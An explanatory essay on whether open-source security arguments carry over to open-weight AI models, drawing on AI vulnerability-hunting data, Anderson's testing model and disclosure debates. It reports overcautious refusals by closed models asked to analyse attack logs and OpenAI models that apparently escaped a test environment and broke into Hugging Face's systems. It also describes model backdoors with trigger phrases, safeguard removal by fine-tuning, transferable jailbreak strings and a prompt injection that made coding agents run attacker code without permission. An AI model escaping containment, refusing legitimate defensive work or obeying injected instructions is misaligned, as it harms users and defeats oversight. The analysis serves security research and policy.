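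By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) says the model reported 23,019 flaws in open-source software and rated about 6,200 of them high or critical. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6% as real, according to Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a company blog. The same blog says Mozilla patched 271 of the model's findings in one version of Firefox. At the average rate in Shi and colleagues' data, about 180 a year, people would have needed a year and a half to find that many.

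Anthropic's public ledger, which covers some of the findings and their outcomes, lists far fewer repairs. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the ledger. The September figures below come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

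| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that Anthropic reports | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

By November, Anthropic had reported about 5,080 of the flaws in the ledger to the people who maintain the affected open-source projects. Only 4% of those were marked as fixed, and only 15 fixes had been added in two months. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

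The ledger probably undercounts repairs. Mozilla's 271 patches alone exceed the ledger's total of 217, so the ledger seems to leave out work that partners do on their own products. Maintainers may also fix a flaw without anyone updating the entry. But the gap between findings and repairs is so wide that missing records probably don't explain all of it.

One cause is that people have to check what the model finds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic said in October that its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The company had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, and released a tool that lets projects request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

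This moves work to people who may have little time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and 19 were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, which is hard to reconcile with cURL's experience. Part of the explanation may be that cURL is unusually well tested, since false alarms make up more of the reports when few real flaws remain.

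OpenAI runs a similar effort, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits. A Hacker News commenter, apparently quoting OpenAI, says OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently found four of the six flaws that developers later fixed in one release of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. If so, different searchers are finding many of the same flaws. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger also suggest this, though some may come from repeated runs of the same model.

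### Faster searching by both sides

AI increases the amount of testing that defenders can do, but attackers can use it too. Suppose it makes everyone $m$ times as fast at finding flaws. A program has already had $t$ hours of ordinary testing, and defenders then add $s$ hours of testing with AI. An attacker who also has AI succeeds, per hour, at the rate

$$E=\frac{mK}{t+ms}$$

If $K=5$, $t=100{,}000$ and $m=10$, an attacker before AI needed 20,000 hours on average to find a flaw. Once attackers have AI, they need only 2,000, because all the past testing was done at the old speed. Defenders need 90,000 hours of AI-assisted testing to bring the average back to 20,000. Similarly, if code was tested without the source and attackers then obtain the source, they need less time to find a flaw.

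Running at once, 1,000 copies of a model would finish that much work in under four days. In the long run, the extra speed cancels out, just as $\lambda$ does in Anderson's model. Attackers gain most before defenders have repeated the search with the new tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first to try to get that search done before attackers had a similar model. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* raises the possibility that organisations might also use open-weight models to harden their own software.

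All of this holds for open and closed systems alike if AI speeds up everyone equally and finds the same flaws as people do, only sooner. If it finds kinds of flaws that nobody had looked for, earlier testing gives almost no protection against them, as happened with the banks' cryptographic processors.

The search is also useful only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. To cancel a tenfold increase in search speed, developers have to remove about $2.3K$ additional flaws. That is about 12 if $K=5$, but about 285 if $K=124$, the value implied by OpenBSD's records. People reported about half that many flaws in OpenBSD in seven and a half years. AI can find 285 flaws in days, but human maintainers working at their usual pace may need years to fix them.

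### How much secrecy still buys

AI models that can read compiled code would lower $\lambda$ and so weaken the protection that secrecy gives. If everyone outside the vendor benefits equally, a system whose testers and attackers all lack the source code remains as secure as an open one. A vendor whose own staff do most of the testing loses more, because its advantage over an open system is a factor of $\lambda$.

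Faster searching makes secrecy less protective even if $\lambda$ stays the same. In the race to find a single flaw, the vendor needed 10 days, attackers without the source needed 50, and a patch took another 30 days to reach users. The table shows how AI would change the outcome.

| Situation | Attackers find the flaw | Users have the patch | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, $\lambda=5$ | Day 50 | Day 40 | 0 |
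| $\lambda$ falls to 2 | Day 20 | Day 40 | 20 |
| Everyone searches ten times faster, $\lambda=5$ | Day 5 | Day 31 | 26 |
| Everyone searches ten times faster and $\lambda$ falls to 2 | Day 2 | Day 31 | 29 |

If the program were open, its users would be exposed for 30 days in every case. The closed vendor's advantage shrinks from 30 days to between one and ten because secrecy delays only the search for bugs, and getting the patch to users now takes most of the time. To regain the advantage, the vendor would have to deliver patches faster.

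AI providers could influence this balance through the searches they permit. If a provider let its model search source code but not compiled code, anyone, including attackers, could use the model on open software, while only the vendor could use it on a closed product. Closed products would then regain much of the protection that secrecy used to give, though only against attackers who depended on that provider.

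However, the rule would also take the tool away from independent researchers who check closed products, and they are more likely than criminals to obey it. If attackers used another model that cut their difficulty to 1.5 while honest outside testers were still at 5, a closed product that relied on those testers would fail more than three times as often as an open one with the same $K$ and $t$. A vendor with plenty of its own testers would be at less risk. The effect would also depend on how well the provider could tell a vendor's staff, or a licensed researcher, from an attacker.

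### From patch to attack

Attackers used to need skill and patience to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, which gave users some time to install the patch. In July 2026 Louis Nyffenegger, who runs the training company PentesterLab, argued that AI has made this work quick and easy. An attacker can get an explanation of a code change from a model in seconds, and can easily ask again if the first explanation is wrong.

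PentesterLab (2026) describes two flaws from the preceding days, one in the programming library Fastjson and one in the website software WordPress. Other people had working exploits for both before the original researchers published their full account. In the Fastjson case, a public mention of the flaw was enough to start them looking. Two examples don't show how much faster attackers have become overall, but they fit the wider trend towards attacks that begin around the time a flaw is patched, or even earlier.

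Open projects are more exposed to this because a fix can be public before users can install it. In Schoen's figures for three open-source browser projects, developers published a fix an average of nine days after receiving a report, but took another 37 days to release a version that contained it. For WebKit, which Apple's Safari uses, that second delay was 61 days. Firefox's developers hold back security fixes to shorten the gap. Some maintainers have tried to disguise a fix by mixing it with unrelated changes, but Nyffenegger doubts that this still works, since a model can read thousands of changed lines without fatigue.

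Closed vendors have a similar problem if models can compare two versions of a compiled program. Rescorla thought these vendors might be able to fix flaws quietly, but such comparisons would make that harder. Closed software would then lose an advantage, which would narrow the gap between open and closed software.

AI also affects both sides of Rescorla's inequality. If several models find the same flaws, the chance of rediscovery $p_r$ is higher than he assumed, and staying silent is more dangerous. But when attackers can quickly turn a patch into an exploit, the harm from disclosure $C_{\text{pub}}$ also rises. Both changes strengthen the case for telling the developer at once and delaying public details until most users have the patch. A closed vendor can delay those details more easily than a project that develops its fixes in public.

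### Who does the repairs

A company that finds a flaw in a product it bought can ask the vendor to fix it, but many open-source projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, and some have none. Gunnar Hellekson, an executive at the open-source company Red Hat, told TechTarget that in such cases "there's no one you can call". Red Hat has an interest in making this claim because it sells support for open-source software, but the cURL and Glasswing figures suggest that the shortage of maintainers is real.

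Several companies have offered to help. In May 2026, Red Hat and IBM announced Project Lightwell, which they describe as a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. The security company Chainguard committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and aims to maintain projects that nobody else looks after. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

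AI may also speed up repairs. Nyffenegger thinks it already helps maintainers understand reports, write patches and release them, and that defenders who improve their code every week still have the advantage. Closed vendors can pay people to do this work, but older companies often have very large programs with years of postponed maintenance, and outsiders can't repair those programs for them.

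## What carries over from software to model weights

In July 2026 the old argument about open and closed software became an argument about AI policy. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, defended open weights in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

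### The letter and the reply

The signatories argue that closed models can be breached, be misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few providers hold all the strongest models, each provider is a single point of failure. When the weights are public, many teams can look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The signatories cite open-source software, which they think has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

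They add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. An incident that month supports this claim. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* describes.

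Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. He replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*, where he denied ever having wanted a ban but disputed two of the letter's claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. One reason is that developers can hardly monitor or restrict an open-weight model. Another is that an attack may take far less time to prepare than a defence, which is his main worry about biological weapons.

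"Necessarily" is Amodei's word; the signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they stated without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability, and they relied on the software precedent without examining how closely models resemble software.

Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA gains from every model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it holds. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. Critics such as David Sacks, a White House adviser, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But commercial interest does not predict every position. OpenAI also sells mostly closed models, yet it signed the letter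 days after the Axios article grouped it with Anthropic.

Both sides say that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and both accept that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them. Neither wants to assume that closed models are safer. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, and Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. They disagree mainly about whether the experience of open-source software is a good guide to what will happen with models.

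### An early objection to the comparison

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the benefits of open-source software do not automatically transfer to foundation models. They used a list of questions from the AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, which asks whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, whether attackers and defenders can each understand and use it, how many more people will work on defences after publication, and whether there is a good fix and how hard it is to spread.

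Seger and colleagues thought publication is usually the better choice for software, because attackers would probably find the flaws themselves, and patches are fairly easy to write, usually work completely and reach users through automatic updates. For advanced models, they expected publication to teach attackers more, and fixes to be slow, partial and difficult to spread. They also pointed out that a safety update often removes something the model could do before. A user who wants an image generator to produce nude art, for example, has a reason to keep the old version. They concluded that developers should not openly release some highly capable models, at least at first, but called their judgement about attack and defence tentative.

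Seger and colleagues are more optimistic about software than the evidence supports. Anderson's result gives neither side an advantage, and organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the actively exploited flaws. Seger and colleagues themselves acknowledge that developers who build on open-source code usually fail to install its updates. So models differ from software less in how well patches spread than in whether a reliable patch exists and whether the person running the model wants to install it.

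Other researchers have defended parts of the comparison. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that AI companies are repeating mistakes that software companies made decades ago. Many AI services' terms of use forbid or discourage the work of finding flaws, much as software vendors once threatened the people who reported them. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) suggests that open weights might make vulnerabilities easier to detect, as open source code does. Seger and colleagues partly agree, because some abilities appear only after people have modified a model, sometimes months after its release, and outsiders need to be able to fine-tune the model to look for them.

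### Translating the terms

No published work appears to apply Anderson's formula to AI models. Hall and colleagues cite his textbook but not the equivalence result. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison of open software with open models, but it does not model testing and attack mathematically. The mapping below and the calculations based on it are therefore new analysis, not established results.

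| Term in the software argument | When someone attacks the model | When someone uses the model to attack others |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness that lets an outsider turn the model against its user | A dangerous ability that the safeguards fail to block |
| Tester | The developer's staff, outside researchers, and users who report problems | The same people |
| Attacker | Someone who feeds the model malicious text, or plants it in the training data | The person using the model |
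| Patch | A retrained model or a new filter, which the user wants | A stronger safeguard, which the misuser does not want |
| Difficulty factor $\lambda$ | How many times harder weaknesses are to find without the weights | The same for a closed model, but irrelevant to someone who has the weights and can remove the safeguards |

The middle column is close to ordinary software security, but even there the formula $K/t$ is less well supported than it was for programs. It assumes many separate flaws that are each removed once somebody finds them. A model composes a new answer each time, so it can produce unsafe output even if its developer was honest and its training data were clean. One weakness can also show up in thousands of different prompts. For instance, models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that were rare in their training data, so translating a request may be enough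 to get an answer. In Adams's records, the failure rates of IBM's flaws varied very widely. Without similar records for models, applying $K/t$ to them is only an assumption.

The difficulty factor $\lambda$ also works differently. In software, it is above 1 mainly because people can read source code. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, but a computer can use them to calculate how a small change to a prompt would alter the answer, and so search for harmful prompts automatically. In an experiment that Seger and colleagues describe, researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

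Access to the weights also helps testers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who have the weights can run stronger attacks, study the model's inner workings and fine-tune it. To this extent Anderson's symmetry carries over, since the same access helps both attackers and testers find flaws faster.

Anderson's definition of openness links finding flaws to repairing them, but that link does not carry over to model weights. A tester who finds a string of characters that defeats a model learns that the model fails, but not how to fix it. Publishing weights may therefore make flaws much easier to find but hardly any easier to fix.

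### What outsiders can check

The letter's claim about hidden failures is sound but limited. Users of a closed model have to trust that the provider is running the advertised model and that no update has changed its behavior. With downloaded weights, they can confirm that they have the published file and test the same version for as long as they like. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that outsiders can check a developer's claims against what the model does and rehearse attacks with the tools real attackers would use.

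But a model can contain hidden behaviour even when its weights are public. Anyone can check a program by compiling its published source code and comparing the result, bit by bit, with the distributed version. Zingg and colleagues point out that there is no practical equivalent for large models. Retraining one is very expensive, and training twice on the same data produces different weights. A developer or an intruder can also use only a few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. In theory, some backdoors are impossible to detect even with the weights.

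Auditors cannot tell from weights alone how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, which is one reason Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* calls for developers to release data and code too. Releasing them would help auditors, but it would also show attackers which languages the safety training neglected. The "many eyes" argument applies most directly to the ordinary code that comes with a model. Some models on Hugging Face have included malicious loading scripts, which a reviewer can read and report like any other program.

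### The closed model's advantage

A typical closed model belongs in the third row of the table of testers and attackers, because the developer's staff work with the weights while attackers can only use the service. If nobody else tests the model, then under the formula it is $\lambda$ times as secure as an open-weight model with the same testing.

Outside testing reduces this advantage, as it did for commercial software. Suppose staff test a closed model for 100,000 hours with the weights, outsiders test it only through the service, and $K$ and $\lambda$ are both 5. The table compares it with an open-weight model that gets the same total testing, all with the weights.

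| Outside testing (hours) | Closed model: average time between successful attacks | Open-weight model: average time between successful attacks | Advantage of the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 110,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 3.7 times |
| 500,000 | 200,000 hours | 120,000 hours | 1.7 times |
| 5,000,000 | 1,100,000 hours | 1,020,000 hours | 1.1 times |

In the first row, publishing the weights would have to attract another 400,000 hours of testing for the open model to match the closed one, eight times what outsiders were already doing. These figures also make the open model look better than it should, because they assume that developers can fix it as easily as the closed one and that every user installs the fixes.

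A popular chatbot has far more users than any software beta test, but most of them are not looking for flaws, so outside testing does not necessarily find more than the developer's own. Ordinary use did little to expose attacks on the banks' cryptographic processors in 20 years. Seger and colleagues report that when OpenAI ran an early trial that rewarded people for reporting safety problems in ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed. One early trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that the developer's staff were doing much of the useful testing.

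Providers have another advantage that Anderson's model leaves out. Attacks on a closed model run on the provider's computers, so the provider can learn from the attempts it notices. Attackers therefore do some of the provider's testing, and they risk losing their accounts. With open weights, they can practise in private for as long as they want.

However, the provider does not fully control $\lambda$. If prompts that defeat an open model also defeat a closed one, each release of a similar open model makes the closed one easier to attack. Theft of the closed model's weights would help attackers even more. In the first row of the table, it would reduce the average time they need from 110,000 hours to 22,000.

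Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give a different reason to doubt the closed system's advantage. In their model, well-meaning and malicious searchers are equally skilled and choose which systems to examine. Only closed systems cost anything to examine, and malicious searchers are more willing to bear that cost because they tend to gain more from a flaw. If examining a closed system takes $50,000 worth of work, a researcher hoping for a $20,000 reward will look elsewhere, but a criminal who can sell the flaw for $500,000 will still examine it.

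Park and Park prove that malicious searchers then make more than their share of the first discoveries in closed systems, and less than their share in open ones, when discoveries are weighted by the systems' value. If they are 20% of searchers, they make more than 20% of the weighted discoveries in closed systems. But every searcher in this model has to pay to examine a closed system, so it has no equivalent of a developer's staff, who already have the weights. The model also ends when someone finds a flaw, and leaves out how hard the flaw is to repair. The result is a good reason for AI companies to welcome and pay outside researchers, but a weaker reason to publish weights.

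A developer can also give selected outsiders the weights, or deeper access through a special service, without publishing anything. This adds testers to the third row but gives attackers no new access. Seger and colleagues recommend such arrangements but warn that a company free to choose its auditors may choose friendly ones.

### When the attacker already has the model

These calculations treat the attacker as someone trying to get past a defence. A criminal who has downloaded a model doesn't need to find a flaw in its safeguards, because fine-tuning can remove them. If that takes $c$ hours, the effort needed to misuse an open-weight model is roughly

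$$\min\left(\frac{t}{K},\,c\right)$$

where $t/K$ is the average time needed to find a prompt that defeats the safeguards. With $K=5$ and 150,000 hours of testing, the search takes 30,000 hours. If removing the safeguards takes 20 hours, the criminal needs only 20. Ten times as much testing would raise the first figure to 300,000 and leave the second unchanged. For many models $c$ is close to zero, because someone else has already done the work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the number of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands.

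Someone trying to misuse a closed model normally has to keep searching for flaws, and each flaw the provider fixes makes the search longer. More testing can therefore reduce misuse of a closed model, but it does little to reduce misuse of an open one unless it leads developers to leave out dangerous abilities.

Installing patches doesn't protect the victims either. A company that patches its web server leaves attackers with one fewer target, but Zingg and colleagues observe that when an honest user installs a safer version of a model, the public is in as much danger as before, because the criminal keeps the old version.

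Privacy technology is a better software precedent for this kind of misuse. Hall and colleagues recall that security researchers overwhelmingly supported encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website, although criminals use both. The researchers reasoned that the functions that help criminals also protect dissidents and journalists. Hall and colleagues add that such a judgement depends on context. It requires weighing the benefit to honest users against the harm that others do with the tool, and neither $K/t$ nor $\lambda$ measures that balance.

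## Finding and fixing flaws once weights are public

Anderson's model assumes that programmers fix each flaw as soon as anyone finds it, so testing makes a system safer. Outsiders can search published weights for flaws with better tools than any hosted service allows, but that assumption fails because nobody can fix the copies that other people have already saved.

### What full access reveals

When a hosted model refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Someone with the weights can find out by fine-tuning the model for the harmful task and measuring how well it performs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls this test a crucial step before an open-weight release, because criminals can fine-tune the model the same way once it is released. OpenAI ran such tests on its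 gpt-oss models before publishing them.

Full access to one model can also expose flaws in others. Strings of characters that researchers developed using open models also bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Once a closed model's provider notices such a string, it can block it for every customer with one new filter, while each holder of an open model has to block it separately. A flaw found in an open model may therefore be fixed in closed models first.

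### Backdoors that tests miss

Some flaws are deliberate. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into a small open-weight model from Alibaba and ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports that the model handled all 50 ordinary test requests correctly and carried out the hidden command in all 50 requests that contained the trigger phrase. In a demonstration, it leaked a project's login credentials. The experiment cost less than $50.

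Fifty tests are too few to rule out even an ordinary flaw, because one that appears in 5% of requests has an 8% chance of appearing in none of the 50. A backdoor can go undetected through far more tests. If its trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers, and trying a million a day would take about 2,700 years.

The $K/t$ argument assumes that, apart from the factor $\lambda$, flaws that are hard for testers to find are also hard for attackers to find. A backdoor is nearly impossible for testers to find by trial and error, yet the person who planted it can use it at once. Ordinary testing therefore hardly reduces the danger, however long it continues.

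Other research suggests that a backdoor can require only a tiny change to the weights. Some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, keep part of what they have learned in a separate memory within the weights. *BadEngram* (2026), a study by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, describes a backdoor hidden entirely in such a memory. In a controlled experiment, the backdoor worked on 96.6% of requests that contained the trigger and misfired on 0.1% of similar requests without it, and the model's accuracy on ordinary requests was 99.6%. About a month later, Microsoft researchers planted backdoors in AI agents by editing as few as six neurons, the small computing units that make up a model, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

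*BadEngram* reports that its backdoor was easy to remove. With the memory's original values restored, the trigger worked at most 0.32% of the time. So repair can be simple for someone who has a clean copy and knows which part to replace, but most people who download a model wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check where a model came from before they test what it does, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Their joint guidance of October 2026, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, recommends cryptographic signatures, which let a user confirm that a file matches the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, they advise companies to record its integrity as an open risk.

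A signature protects against tampering after publication, but not against a backdoor that was already in the developer's file. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small language models from scratch on data that included 0.1% poisoned text, then turned them into coding agents using only clean data. The clean training did not remove the backdoor. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present, and the attack worked better on larger models.

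This threat applies to closed models too, because their developers also train on text from the public web. But once somebody discovers the backdoor, the provider of a closed model can withdraw the model the same day, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people and hope the warning reaches everyone who has a copy.

### From discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher finds that a company's email assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages. If the assistant uses a closed model, the researcher reports the flaw to the provider, which can add a filter quickly and retrain the model later. Both changes happen on the provider's computers, so every customer has them from the next request. Customers don't need to install anything, or even know the flaw existed.

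The developer of an open-weight model can take down the old version and publish a corrected one, which can make the old one obsolete sooner, as the UK AI Security Institute notes. But copies people have already saved do not change. People may also have fine-tuned the old version, merged it with other models or compressed it to run on cheaper machines. A fix to the original does not reach these modified versions unless their makers repeat that work on the corrected model.

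In 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard spent a week working around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, until it produced instructions for making chemical weapons. They told Moonshot and received no reply, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A closed provider could also have ignored the report. But even if Moonshot had released a perfect fix, people could still have run the old weights.

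Even honest users have reasons to keep an old version. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* presents the stability of a fixed version as one of the main attractions of open weights. A business that has tested a model on hundreds of its own documents may have to repeat those tests after an update, because the update could change the model's tone or the format of its answers. Companies delay ordinary software patches for much the same reason. The provider of a closed model usually decides when to update it, which makes flaws easier to fix but the model less stable for users.

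An honest holder can also deal with a flaw without changing the weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA expect retrained weights to arrive too slowly for some new threats, so they advise companies to add controls around a model that are quick to update, such as input filters, limits on access and human oversight. A company whose email assistant obeys instructions hidden in messages could filter out suspicious ones. This works like a patch, but each company has to hear about the flaw and install its own, and Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that attackers may act on the same information.

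Shared tools could make that work cheaper. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The suite combines a common list of risks with tests for them and further training to reduce them. It should help companies that want a safer model, but it can do nothing about people who don't want one.

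### Why testing stops helping old copies

The $K/t$ formula shows how much depends on updates. Suppose testers put $t_0$ hours into a model before its release and another $s$ hours afterwards. If every fix reaches every user, the failure rate falls as before. If nobody updates a copy, its failure rate stays where it was on the day of release:

$$E_{\text{updated}}=\frac{K}{t_0+s}\qquad\qquad E_{\text{frozen}}=\frac{K}{t_0}$$

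The later testing finds about $K\ln\frac{t_0+s}{t_0}$ flaws, all of which remain in the frozen copy. The table uses $K=5$ and 10,000 hours of testing before release. The middle columns give the average time an attacker would need to find a flaw without help.

| Testing after release (hours) | Every copy updated | Half of the copies updated | No copies updated | Known flaws in a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
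| 0 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 0 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 hours | 2,700 hours | 2,000 hours | 3.5 |
| 90,000 | 20,000 hours | 3,600 hours | 2,000 hours | 11.5 |
| 990,000 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 23 |

The "half" column assumes that attackers choose copies at random. Updating half of the copies can at most double the average time, because the other half remain as weak as before. If 90% of holders update, the average time can increase at most tenfold.

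The figures for frozen copies also overstate their security. They describe an attacker who searches alone, but an attacker can look up a flaw once someone publishes it. By the time total testing has doubled, there is about a 97% chance that testers have found at least one flaw, assuming flaws are independent. From then on, publishing one flaw can cut the attacker's search from 2,000 hours to a few minutes.

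So if nobody updates a copy or protects it with filters, discovering its flaws can only help attackers, because the flaws stay in place. This conclusion doesn't depend on the $1/t$ curve, which is just an assumption for AI models.

Discovering a flaw can still help the developer improve its next model, and can persuade some people who hold the current weights to switch to that model. It also informs people deciding whether to use the current model. But these benefits take time and reach only people who pay attention.

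In his argument about disclosure, Rescorla compared the harm from publishing a flaw, $C_{\text{pub}}$, with the harm if an attacker found it first. For a closed model, $C_{\text{pub}}$ can be close to zero, because the provider can repair the flaw for everyone before the researcher publishes it. With downloaded weights, delaying publication gives the developer time to prepare a new version and careful users time to install it, but users who don't install it are exposed whenever the flaw is published. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a popular open-weight model may therefore have no good time to publish it.

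Testing before release is more useful than testing afterwards because it improves every copy. Developers can get more of it by offering a model as a service before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this in 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it opened to users on 23 October while promising the weights by 4 November. The plan left at most 12 days in which Moonshot could still change the model for everyone, which is a short test for a model that people may use for years.

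### Safeguards the holder can remove

The table applies to a holder who wants the model to be secure. A holder who wants to misuse it has no interest in fixing its flaws and can also remove the safeguards it came with.

Developers train a model to refuse requests by adjusting the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills. This training teaches the model when to refuse but mostly leaves its knowledge intact. Someone who has the weights can adjust them again to remove the refusals, and this usually takes little effort because the model doesn't need to learn anything new. Customers of a closed model can't do this unless the provider sells fine-tuning, and then the provider can inspect their training data.

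Many people who misuse models don't need to remove the safeguards themselves. In November 2025 the MIT researcher Stephen Casper counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, 2025). He searched for "uncensored" and "abliterated", a nickname for models that no longer refuse requests. In 2026 CBS News found more than 8,000 under "abliterated" alone. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version.

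People who download these versions also put themselves at risk, because any altered model can carry a backdoor. Someone who wants to use a model to attack other people may therefore be attacked through it. ProjectDiscovery chose these versions for its title because they are the most popular reason to download altered weights from a stranger.

Some open-weight models have few effective safeguards to remove. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model helped with exploits and offensive cyber operations, and its safeguards did not block either, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. To measure what the closed American models could do, the institutes had to switch off the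 safeguards used in their public versions.

### Safeguards that stay with the provider

Monitoring, filters and account bans aren't included in the weights because they rely on programs and people that stand between the model and its users. A rate limit counts the requests that arrive at a provider's computers, and a ban stops someone from logging in to them. A person who runs the model on their own computer sends the provider no requests and needs no account.

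De Gregorio (2025) argues in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that investigators will struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model, because whoever holds the weights can disable the watermarks and need not keep records. He also argues that European rules have a gap, because under the draft code of practice he examined, developers were to guard unreleased weights and monitor models on the market, and neither measure helps once the weights are public.

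Developers can publish filters together with the weights. The UK AI Security Institute says that anyone with the weights can trivially disable these filters, but that they still help prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people. They also save honest companies from having to build their own. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly write that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". A bank can run an open-weight model with filters as strict as any closed provider's, even though a criminal can run the same model without any.

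Monitoring matters most when other safeguards have failed. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News notes that Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. If these people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have found out about the misuse.

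Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which has observed that people who make sexual abuse images of children favour open models because they can run them offline, where there are few opportunities to detect the crime.

### How closed models' safeguards fail

Anthropic's discovery also revealed a partial failure, since Claude's other safeguards had evidently not stopped those users from the start. A provider can act only on the misuse it notices, and someone careful may hide misuse by spreading innocent-looking questions over several accounts. Garraghan's company found that jailbreaking AI models in general has become common and fairly easy.

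Closed models can also fail their users. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, tested two popular coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in a mode where the agents are supposed to ask permission before running anything risky. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that when a user asked the agents to review open-source code containing an attacker's hidden instructions, they misjudged the attacker's program as harmless and ran it on the user's machine without asking. The attack worked with several models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

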